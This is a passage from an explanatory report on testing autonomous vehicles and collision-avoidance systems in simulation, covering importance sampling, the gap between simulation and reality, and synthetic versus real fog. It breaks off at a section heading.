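ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that instructs pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted it in 2018 as the successor to TCAS, the system then in use. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing ACAS X. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

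The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, and their probabilities came from a model based on American radar data. The simulated pilots always obeyed ACAS X, responding five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones. The software ran 2,000 simulations of each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near-collisions in 18 of the encounters. It also ran 1,000 simulations of each of 100 three-aircraft encounters and found near-collisions in 25 of those. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found no near-collisions.

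Several near-collisions resulted from bad timing. In one, ACAS X instructed an aircraft to climb away from another, but the two crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the aircraft began its climb from below the other one. Other near-collisions happened only when an aircraft turned very sharply or a pilot briefly did the opposite of the instruction before obeying it. Lee and colleagues considered such manoeuvres extremely unlikely in practice. Making ACAS X intervene earlier would prevent some of these near-collisions but also cause more needless alerts.

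The encounters between three aircraft revealed a fault in the design. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got instructions to fly at the same vertical rate, and they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this rare problem, which also affected TCAS, and were working on it.

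The search chose the pilots' manoeuvres to bring the aircraft together, so the 18 near-collisions it found in 100 encounters don't show how often ACAS X would fail in normal use. In about six million simulated encounters based on the same traffic model, a later version had a near-collision in only 0.017%, about a thousandth of that rate. The 82 encounters in which the search found no near-collision don't prove that the system is safe either, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a near-collision may have been impossible from those starting positions or the search may have missed it.

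A variant of the method compares two systems by running them side by side with the same random seeds and rewarding cases in which only one fails. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS, from 10 starting situations. It also found 39 that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X, from 22 starting situations. The higher count for TCAS is consistent with the results of random sampling, in which ACAS X reduced the risk of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

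Developers could use the same method to compare an update of their driving software with the previous version. They would search directly for situations that the update handles worse, which an improved average can hide.

The aviation tests covered traffic and pilot behaviour but not weather. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots' manoeuvres were the only disturbances.

### Estimating a rate with importance sampling

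To estimate a failure rate, engineers must account for how often each situation occurs. Let P(x) be the real-world probability of situation x, and let I(x) equal 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

p = Σ I(x) P(x),

where Σ means adding up over all situations. Plain sampling draws n situations according to P and counts the share that end in failure. Its relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true rate, is

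√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np).

Since np is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs. Even then, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20% on either side of the estimate.

Importance sampling draws situations from a different distribution, q, which statisticians call the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

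p = Σ I(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × q(x).

The failure rate is therefore also the average of I(x) × P(x) / q(x) over situations drawn from q. To estimate it, engineers run the simulations, give each failure a weight of w = P(x) / q(x), add up the weights and divide by the number of runs.

Suppose that a robotaxi meets dense fog on 1 drive in 1,000 and that a pedestrian steps out in front of it on 1 drive in 100, independently of the fog. It fails only when both happen, and then in 10% of cases. The failure rate is

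0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in a million.

A developer could set the simulator to produce dense fog in a fifth of the runs and a pedestrian stepping out in half of them. Both would then occur together in 10% of runs, so the car would fail in 1 run in 100. Each failure would have a weight of

(0.001 / 0.2) × (0.01 / 0.5) = 0.005 × 0.02 = 1/10,000.

In 10,000 runs, the developer would expect 100 failures and an estimated rate of

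100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1 in a million.

With 100 failures, the relative error is again about 10%, so 10,000 runs give the precision that would otherwise take 100 million. The reduction is this large because every failure has the same weight. When the weights vary widely, a few heavily weighted failures can dominate the estimate, and it takes more runs to reach the same precision.

*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) describes the ideal proposal, which would draw only failures, each in proportion to its real-world probability. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, p, so a single run would give p exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p, but a good proposal should come close to it. Failures from an earlier search can therefore help engineers decide which situations to draw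 more often.

Sarkar and Czarnecki applied importance sampling to a human driver cutting in ahead of an automated car. Their method was about 10,000 times faster than plain sampling. But the proposal distribution controlled only the other vehicle's speed and the gap it left, and they modeled the automated car's software with a simple formula. Real driving involves many more variables, which makes a good proposal distribution much harder to find.

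### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the proposal can draw every situation in which the system fails. Suppose the robotaxi also encounters a flooded road on 1 drive in 10,000 and fails on 1% of those drives. That adds another one in a million to its failure rate, bringing it to two in a million.

If the proposal never draws a flood, the estimate will still be about one in a million, with a relative error of 10%. The resulting confidence interval, roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million, doesn't include the true rate. Running a million simulations instead of 10,000 would cut the stated error to 1%, but the estimate would still be half the true rate, and nothing in the results would show that floods were missing.

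Drawing floods very rarely is hardly better. If the proposal drew a flood in one of every million runs, each flood failure would have a weight of 100. The estimate would be correct on average, but only because a rare, very large overestimate would offset the usual underestimates. Out of 10,000 sets of 10,000 runs, about 9,999 would contain no flood failure and give an estimate of around one in a million. The remaining set would give an estimate of about one in a hundred.

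Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, describe the same danger, which arises when failures fall into two separate regions and the proposal concentrates on one. They find all the important regions and combine proposals, one for each. They can guarantee good results for certain neural networks whose inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution or a mixture of such distributions. There is no such guarantee for complete driving software in a simulated city, which is much harder to analyse.

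The risk is greatest for conditions that nobody thought to include. A team that overlooked floods when collecting training data could easily overlook them again when designing the proposal. A broad search for any kind of failure is a useful check, because finding one outside the proposal's range would show that the estimated rate is too low.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic to act as the proposal distribution for importance sampling. The vehicles around the tested car normally behave like those in recordings of human driving. At certain moments, one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability learned by a neural network. The software then weights any crash by how likely it would have been in ordinary traffic.

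Training this network is difficult because of the curse of rarity. Reinforcement learning often suffers from sparse rewards, as *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) notes, and the reward for a crash is very sparse. Feng and colleagues made it less sparse by editing the simulated drives. At each step, the software estimates whether a crash could happen within a short time, such as one second. It discards the steps where it estimates that none could and joins the rest together. The reward for a crash then goes directly to the dangerous decisions before it, instead of passing through hundreds of uneventful steps.

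The researchers first tested the idea on a simpler task, in which a network only had to cause as many crashes as possible. It controlled the eight nearest vehicles, choosing one of 33 actions for each every tenth of a second. Editing the training data removed 80.5% of the drives entirely and 99.3% of all steps. A network trained on the rest learned to make the car crash more often, whereas one trained on all the data made no progress.

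They then estimated a crash rate for a simulated car on a two-lane highway, where each test covered 400 metres.

| | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per crash | 6.3 million | 312 |
| Tests needed for the same precision | 190 million | 91,000 |

Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent in the trained traffic, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100. Uneven weights probably account for the difference, since the two figures would have been about the same if all the crashes had had equal weights.

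After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the rate in ordinary traffic, which is an important check but not a very precise one. The researchers ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, which would have produced only about 37 crashes, so that rate has a relative error of about 16%. The trained traffic could have missed a type of crash that makes up a few percent of the total without the comparison revealing it.

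In one version of the training, the network collected its own training data as it learned, and the resulting traffic gave too low an estimate of the car's crash rate. The problem was easy to miss because the crash rate rose steadily during training, which looked like progress. Feng and colleagues avoided the underestimate by using a fixed policy to collect the data.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real automated car running the open-source software Autoware. It drove among simulated vehicles on a 4-kilometre highway track at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban test track at Mcity, both in Michigan. They claim that, across the simulations and track tests, their method is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, or a factor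 of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of one thousand.

The researchers didn't vary the weather. *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, an article from the US National Science Foundation, explains that they concentrated on moving objects and the shape of the road, and that the method could be extended to weather. The track tests also provide little information about perception, since a car's cameras and lidar can't detect virtual vehicles on an empty track.

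A crash rate from tests that vary only the traffic wouldn't reflect faults caused by fog. Li and colleagues tested a version of Autoware in simulated fog, and it consistently misclassified the fog's reflections as obstacles when visibility fell below 100 metres. It malfunctioned so readily that they stopped testing it.

### What it would take to include weather

To include weather in an estimated failure rate, a developer must know how often each kind of weather occurs, because the real-world probability P appears in every weight. If dense fog affected 1 drive in 500 and the developer assumed 1 in 1,000, every failure in fog would get half the weight it should, and the estimated rate of such failures would be half the true rate however many simulations the developer ran. Adaptive stress testing has a similar weakness, since a wrong probability can make an unlikely failure look like the most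 likely one.

Weather station data can help estimate how often fog occurs, but not how people behave in it. Drivers may slow down or follow the lights of the car ahead. There may also be fewer pedestrians, in which case the robotaxi example overstates the risk, because it treated fog and pedestrians as independent. Traffic models learn these habits from recordings, so simulated traffic can have its own coverage gap.

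A developer can keep the uncertainty about weather separate by estimating one failure rate for each condition and combining them afterwards. Suppose that a robotaxi fails on 1 drive in 10 million in clear weather and 1 in 1,000 in dense fog, and that dense fog affects 1 drive in 1,000. Its overall failure rate is

0.999 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1.1 in a million.

Fog accounts for about 90% of the failures, although it affects only 0.1% of the drives. If the estimate of how often fog occurs turns out to be wrong, the developer can correct the total failure rate without running more simulations. The separate rates also show that keeping the operator's cars off the road in dense fog would reduce the failure rate to about 1 in 10 million, provided that fog never formed during a trip.

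## Whether simulated failures match real ones

A failure rate from simulation applies to real roads only if the system behaves much the same way in both. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulated test can give the wrong result. A false alarm is a simulated failure that doesn't happen in reality. False confidence occurs when the simulated conditions are easier than the real ones, so the system passes a test that it would fail on the road.

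Missed failures matter more than false alarms before release. A false alarm takes up engineers' time, but they usually investigate a failure before acting on it and may notice the mistake. Few people investigate a pass, so passengers or pedestrians may be the first to discover a failure that the simulation missed.

Failures that the simulation misses are also harder to count than false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 1,300 simulated cases and 26 fail. Checking all 26 for false alarms takes 26 track tests, but any missed failures are among the 1,274 cases that passed. If 1% of those passes are wrong, 15 track tests of randomly chosen passes have an 86% chance of finding no wrong ones. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 track tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1% of the passes are wrong.

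### The same scenarios on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of this kind. They scanned a test site in Concord, California, and built a digital copy of it for a driving simulator. The car ran Apollo, the open-source system that Li and colleagues later tested in fog. It had to turn right while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. A run was unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre, which is 2.1 metres behind its front bumper.

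Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. The researchers ran seven of the simulated cases several times each on a test track, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar settings were unsafe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and so were similar settings | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated result therefore held in 62.5% of the runs of unsafe cases and 93.3% of the runs of safe ones. These are shares of runs, although Fremont and colleagues call them shares of test cases. Both unsafe cases produced at least one unsafe run, and so did one of the five safe cases. The samples are too small to estimate either error rate precisely. Even if the runs were independent, the true share of unsafe runs could be from 24% to 91% for the unsafe cases and up to 32% for the safe ones.

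The one failure that simulation missed was serious. In simulation, the car never came closer than 5.85 metres to the pedestrian. In one track run it came within 1.94 metres, less than a second from a collision, while in two repeats it stayed about 6 metres away. The simulated distance did not indicate the danger, since it was smaller in one of the two robustly safe cases. The better clue was that similar settings had failed.

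Some of the disagreement came from the track rather than the simulator. A person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so its timing varied, and in one case the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. But even when the researchers put the timings measured on the track into the simulator, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly.

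Replays of the six unsafe runs suggested a planning fault in four of them, where Apollo kept switching between giving way and going ahead. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The only collision came after Apollo's perception system lost track of the dummy for at least a second.

Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 300 runs of a single kind of crossing would take twelve half days of driving.

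### Finding the source of the disagreement

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) used a small model car in two indoor rooms to trace disagreements between simulated and real tests to their source. One driving system was a single network that steered from camera images, and the other used a depth sensor to locate obstacles and a planner to avoid them. Each drove in simulation and in reality, with the obstacles in matching places.

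The researchers also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In the first, the real car moved around the room but received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, it received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

| System and course | Reality | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
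|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

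For the same camera network, the simulation produced five failures on the hard course that never happened in reality and missed one in the new room that happened every time. The network had trained on real images, so the five false failures may have occurred because the simulator's artificial images were unfamiliar.

The new room exposed a gap in the training data, because the network had trained only on images from the first room. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulation missed the failure because its scenery didn't reproduce the change of background. A simulator can't reveal such a gap if it leaves out what is new about the condition.

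For the depth-sensor system, the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs on the hard course, in simulation and in reality. Faulty perception had therefore caused the four real failures, and the simulated sensor data was too clean to reproduce them. The simulated car also braked in a 12% shorter distance and turned left in a 45% smaller radius than the real car, but these differences affected the outcome less.

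Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row. This is encouraging, but the samples are tiny, and a model car moving at walking pace is very different from a robotaxi. Testing weather this way would also require real fog, and the virtual pedestrian would have to fade into it correctly.

Some developers check a simulated failure by repeating it in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators. This rule should remove many false alarms, but it can't reveal a failure that all three miss, and it could discard a real one. For example, when Li and colleagues made simulated fog affect lidar as well as cameras, InterFuser failed much more often. If their results had been checked in two other simulators whose fog affected only cameras, the rule could have rejected the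 extra failures as simulator errors.

Emergency manoeuvres are harder to check because the real test is dangerous. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. The real car rotated like the simulated one, but its speed peaked at 5.6 metres per second, against 12.8 in simulation. Measures of the manoeuvre's shape matched directly, but others, such as the rate of turning, matched only after a correction for speed. A failed J-turn can end in a rollover, so the researchers ran the real trials where the risk was lowest. The simulator therefore remains unchecked at the higher speeds, where an error would do the most harm.

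### Simulated and measured weather

Comparing simulated weather with a track test is difficult because testers can't reproduce the same fog. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists this as a weakness of track testing in general. Recordings from public roads have other problems. According to *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026), real foggy scenes are hard to label and the datasets usually lack visibility measurements.

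Fog chambers offer a partial solution. The research organisation CEREMA runs one in Clermont-Ferrand, France, that is 30 metres long and 5.5 metres wide. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) says operators can choose between small and large droplets and adjust the visibility. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) explains that an instrument measures how much light gets through and controls the fog continuously.

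*SynFog* (2024) compared simulated and real fog on a smaller scale, using an indoor chamber and a virtual copy with the same lighting, objects and camera. As the fog in the chamber cleared, the camera took a photograph every second and a laser measured the fog's density. The *SynFog* simulation, which also models how the camera forms an image, followed the measured brightness trend in each colour as the fog thickened, but the standard formula did not. *FogDrive* uses that formula for its camera images, so its detector scores may not carry over to real fog. However, this comparison covered the brightness of the images, not what a detector finds in them.

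The evidence that simulated lidar fog matches real fog is weaker. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) compares a simulated scene with a real foggy one of similar layout and finds a similar half-circle of false points near the car. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) also relies on visual inspection, in this case of a sample frame from Waymo Open. A visual match suggests that the simulation produces the right kind of effect, but it is weak evidence that the effect is as strong as in real fog.

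A 30-metre chamber is long enough for the earlier example of a car that stops from 50 km/h in 23 metres, but not for one that needs 78 metres to stop from 100 km/h. Princeton University's *Adverse Weather Driving Datasets* include a newer benchmark, from a different chamber, that covers distances of up to 200 metres in fog and rain. It comes with a digital copy of the chamber accurate to about a millimetre. Researchers could use such a copy to run one detector on real and simulated versions of the same scene and compare which objects it misses. The benchmark tests distance estimates, so it doesn't yet show whether a detector would miss the same objects in both.

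Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much a lidar detector can learn from simulated scans of snowy streets. They started with simulated streets and added snow using physical formulas. In a second version, a neural network adjusted the strength of each reflection to resemble real snow scans. They tested the detector on real snow scans from the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset. The scores are for detecting cars, out of 100.

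| Training scans | Score on real snow |
|---|---|
| 4,000 simulated, physical formulas only | 4.1 |
| 4,000 simulated, adjusted reflections | 6.0 |
| 2,000 real | 29.6 |
| 2,000 real and 2,000 simulated, physical formulas only | 30.4 |
| 2,000 real and 2,000 simulated, adjusted reflections | 37.7 |
| 4,000 real | 45.2 |

Adding the adjusted scans to 2,000 real scans improved results by 8 points over the real scans alone, but on their own the adjusted scans were a very poor substitute for real snow. Some of that gap must come from differences in the streets and vehicles, but the study included no detector trained on simulated clear weather to separate this effect from that of the snow. Because these results concern training, they don't directly show whether a test in simulated snow would find the same failures as a test in real snow. They do show that the simulated scans lacked much of what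 the detector needed.

A statistical comparison of the reflections looked far better, with a mean squared error of only 0.1% of the maximum. But for that comparison Anand and colleagues applied their method to real snow scans, because no simulated scan has an exact real counterpart. The result is therefore little evidence of the method's accuracy on simulated streets. They had no suitable labelled recordings of rain, so they tested the detector on simulated rain. Those results can't show how well the detector would work in real rain.

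World models can simulate the effects of bad weather on lidar data as well as images. When asked for rain, an NVIDIA system described in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* reduces the share of valid laser returns from 59% to 43%. In fog, it mainly removes returns from beyond 50 metres.

The sizes of the reductions are less convincing. Drizzle, fog, storms and hurricanes each reduced the returns by 18% to 19%, less than the 26% for ordinary rain. A hurricane should block more laser pulses than drizzle does, so the model seems to have learned that bad weather removes points but not how many each kind removes. The comparison used only three simulations per condition, with generated sunny scenes as the baseline. Measurements like those of Xu and colleagues near Seattle would be a better baseline.

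### Why a realistic image can mislead

A detector can respond to details that people don't notice. In the earlier example of a pedestrian in fog, the coat had a brightness of 0.70 and the wall behind it 0.73, a difference of about 8 levels on a 256-level scale. A simulated camera without noise would record that difference exactly, and a detector might find the pedestrian's outline. A real camera adds a small random error to each pixel. If that error were also about 8 levels, the outline would be much harder to find, yet a person comparing the two pictures would see the same grey street in both.

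A simulated failure can also be a false alarm. The image generator could leave a faint pattern that confuses a detector but that an engineer can't see.

The software tested in simulation can also differ from the software in the car. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) interviewed people at several companies, and one participant explained that a network may behave differently after developers compress it to fit the car's computer. A simulated test of the original network then examines a slightly different system from the one in the car, even if the images are realistic. The participants judged a simulator by whether it suited a particular purpose, not by its overall realism.

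Research on the reality gap rarely traces the consequences of a discrepancy between simulation and reality. In their 2026 survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found only 61 that measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even these studies don't necessarily show which discrepancy turns a passed test into a failed one.

### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

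Many researchers test robustness with synthetic corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions to examine whether models that withstand such corruptions also cope with natural changes.

Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so the researchers separated robustness from general accuracy. They defined effective robustness as

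ρ = accuracy on the shifted images − accuracy expected from the score on ordinary images.

For example, suppose a classifier scores 90% on ordinary images and 76% on the shifted ones. If standard classifiers that score 90% on ordinary images usually score 74% on the shifted ones, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set. The correlation was 0.24, so one accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Some individual corruptions, such as blur, were better predictors than the average, but none was consistent. Only training on much larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

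The natural shifts in the study came from new photographs, objects in unusual settings and small changes between video frames, and none involved bad weather. The result is a reason to doubt synthetic fog tests, but it doesn't measure how well they predict failures in real fog.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared artificial with real weather. They tested segmentation networks trained on clear-weather Cityscapes images on 15 synthetic corruptions and on ACDC, the Swiss bad-weather dataset.

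| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The synthetic snow looked unlike real snow to a human observer but predicted the networks' scores best. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. A plausible reason is that this synthetic fog does not vary with distance.

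Agnihotri and colleagues go too far when they conclude that researchers don't need to collect images in real bad weather. Their correlations use raw scores, without the correction for general accuracy that Taori and colleagues made. If every network lost 20 points in synthetic snow and 15 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but the synthetic test would add no information to the clear-weather scores. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. A high correlation can also help researchers rank networks, but it doesn't show how often any of them would miss a pedestrian.

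*DispBench* (2025), a benchmark for networks that estimate depth from two cameras, cites the segmentation result and calls it safe to assume that the same holds for other tasks, but does not test this. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, makes a more defensible claim. It pairs each unfamiliar route with an ordinary one in the same place and with the same traffic, which isolates the effect of one change, and it doesn't claim that the results transfer directly to real roads.

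### What a generated flood can show

In February 2026, Waymo generated a video of a flooded cul-de-sac. About ten weeks later, one of its cars entered floodwater in San Antonio. Four separate claims would have to hold before such a video could show that a car will drive safely in a flood.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo can generate a flood scene | The scene itself | The February video |
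| Waymo tested its driving software in a flood like San Antonio's | A record of the scenario and software version | None |
| The software passed | A pass criterion and the results | None |
| The result holds on the road | Matching tests with real water | None |

Waymo writes in its announcement that simulating the "impossible" prepares its software for rare situations before its cars encounter them on the road. But no public record shows whether the company had tested for the situation its car encountered in San Antonio.

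The crash alone doesn't show where the process failed. Waymo may never have tested the software in simulated water, or the software may have failed that test and still been waiting for a fix. The software may also have passed because the simulation made the water less dangerous than it really was, which would be a case of false confidence.

The software may also have passed a test that differed from the real flood in an important way. In the simulation, floating furniture was a strong hint that the water was deep, and the car could stop safely in the cul-de-sac. The San Antonio car met moving water on a much faster road. A car could stop correctly in the simulation and still drive into the real flood. To rule this out, engineers would have to vary the depth, current, speed limit and visible clues separately, then check at least some of the results with real water on a closed track.

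### Situations nobody anticipated

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objects that most of the remaining risk comes from situations nobody anticipated. Engineers can only request tests for hazards they have thought of, such as flooded roads.

A hypothetical example shows why this could limit progress. Suppose that ten common hazards each cause one failure per million miles, while 10,000 rare ones each cause one per 10 billion miles. Together, the common hazards cause ten failures per million miles, and the rare ones cause one. Fixing all the failures from common hazards would reduce the total rate by 91%. Over the next 200 million miles, the fleet would still have about 200 failures, almost all from different hazards. Fixing the causes of all 200 would lower the remaining rate by only about 2%.

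Waymo's argument for world models amounts to a reply to Koopman, although its announcement doesn't answer him directly. Because Genie 3 learned from far more than Waymo's own drives, the company can explore situations its fleet has never encountered. Developers can also argue that a car doesn't need to have encountered every hazard, as long as it responds sensibly to things it doesn't recognise, for example by slowing down and keeping its distance.

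This reply is only partly convincing. A world model can generate scenes that were never recorded, but someone still has to request them and decide what counts as a pass. Strange scenes are also the hardest to validate. Engineers can compare simulated fog with fog in a chamber, but they are unlikely to have lidar recordings from inside a tornado, so they have less reason to trust a pass in that simulation. A cautious response can also be unsafe, since a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance.

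It is hard to establish how much of the remaining risk comes from unanticipated situations, because nobody can list them in advance. Waymo's five recalls all involved hazards that engineers could have foreseen, such as floods and school buses, so developers still seem to have much to gain from testing known hazards more realistically. But recalls are an imperfect guide to how much of the risk is foreseeable, because regulators and reporters notice familiar hazards more easily, and many hazards look foreseeable once they have caused a failure.

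## What is done when a gap is found

When engineers find a condition that a system handles badly, they have four main responses. The right choice depends on what caused the failure and whether anyone can predict the condition before a trip.

| Response | Failure it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add training data | Coverage gap | May not help in real conditions, and can make the system worse in others |
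| Change the sensors or decision rules | Lost signal or a wrong decision | Extra cost, slower driving or needless stops |
| Detect the condition, then hand over or stop | A condition the system can recognise but not handle | Missed warnings, false alarms and unsafe places to stop |
| Exclude the condition from the ODD | A condition the operator can predict | Lost service, and the condition can still arise during a trip |

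Developers often combine these measures. For example, after the San Antonio flood, Waymo limited where and when its cars drove while it worked on a permanent remedy.

### Training on synthetic fog

Real bad-weather images can close much of a coverage gap, as the ACDC experiments showed, but they are scarce and slow to label. Adding artificial weather to clear recordings avoids both problems, because the cars and pedestrians stay where they were, so the old labels still apply. Whether this appears to work depends heavily on whether researchers test the result in real or artificial weather.

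*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* compared training on fog of fixed and varied density. Its software, Clear2Fog, added fog to about 270,000 clear daytime images from Waymo Open. Visibility was always 150 metres in the fixed set and ranged from 50 to 300 metres between scenes in the varied set. When tested on synthetic fog, detectors trained on 75% of the varied images did about as well as detectors trained on all of the fixed ones. The difference was not statistically significant in three of four comparisons, and in the fourth it was 0.0085 on a score of about 0.32.

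This suggests that more varied images can partly make up for having fewer of them, but the evidence is fairly weak. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, too few to detect a small difference. Ten times as many images raised scores by only 19% to 30%, so the last quarter of the images probably added little, regardless of the fog in them.

The results on real fog were much less encouraging. The researchers used 1,140 foggy images from the Seeing Through Fog dataset. They first tested the detectors without further training, then trained them on about 70% of the real images and tested them on about 15%. They also tried Multifog KITTI, an older synthetic dataset. The scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 1.

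| Earlier training | Real fog, no further training | After training on real fog | The same, with a higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Waymo images | 0.065 | not reported | not reported |
| Clear2Fog, fixed fog | 0.063 | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| Clear2Fog, mixed fog | 0.059 | 0.249 | 0.261 |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.060 | 0.236 | 0.267 |
| No synthetic fog | not applicable | 0.255 | not reported |

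Without real foggy images in their training, the detectors trained on Clear2Fog's images did slightly worse in real fog than the one trained on clear images. Training on mixed fog had looked efficient in the synthetic test, but it gave the worst results in real fog. Further training on roughly 800 real images raised the scores about fourfold, although some of that gain must come from adapting to the new dataset's streets and camera.

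Synthetic fog helped only when the researchers raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to ten times its usual value. Even then, Clear2Fog's best result was 0.006 above the detector trained on real fog alone. The largest gain, 0.012, came from Multifog KITTI. Both differences are small for a test set of about 170 images. The paper gives only one score for the detector trained without synthetic fog, so a higher learning rate might have improved that detector too.

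People judged Clear2Fog's images more realistic than Multifog KITTI's in 93% of 440 side-by-side comparisons, but Clear2Fog's images were no more useful for training.

### A separate detector for each density

Another idea is to train several detectors, each for a different fog density, and let the car switch between them. Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, trained five versions of the detector YOLOv12m on 8,100 Waymo images each. They tested all five on synthetic fog only. The table shows each detector's recall, the share of labelled objects it found, with visibility calculated from the fog formula.

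| Trained on | Recall in clear images | Recall in very heavy fog (25 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 0.363 | 0.076 |
| Light fog (100 m) | 0.346 | 0.225 |
| Moderate fog (50 m) | 0.307 | 0.242 |
| Heavy fog (33 m) | 0.283 | 0.254 |
| Very heavy fog (25 m) | 0.224 | 0.232 |

Chaar and Weidl emphasise that training on very heavy fog raised recall in such fog from 0.076 to 0.232. But the detectors trained on moderate and heavy fog did better in the same test, so the improvement didn't depend on matching the fog density exactly. Training on light fog achieved 96% of the improvement that training on very heavy fog did, and lost very little in clear weather. The detector trained on very heavy fog had 38% lower recall in clear images than the one trained on clear weather.

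Chaar and Weidl suggest that three detectors, for clear weather, light fog and moderate fog, may be enough. One detector trained on a mixture of all five conditions might do just as well, but they didn't test one. With a single detector, the car also wouldn't have to estimate the density of the fog to decide which detector to use, as it must with several.

Lost signal limits all of these detectors. The test counts objects up to 100 metres away, but when visibility is 25 metres, an object 100 metres away keeps only 0.0006% of its contrast.

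### Simulated rain and snow, tested on the real thing

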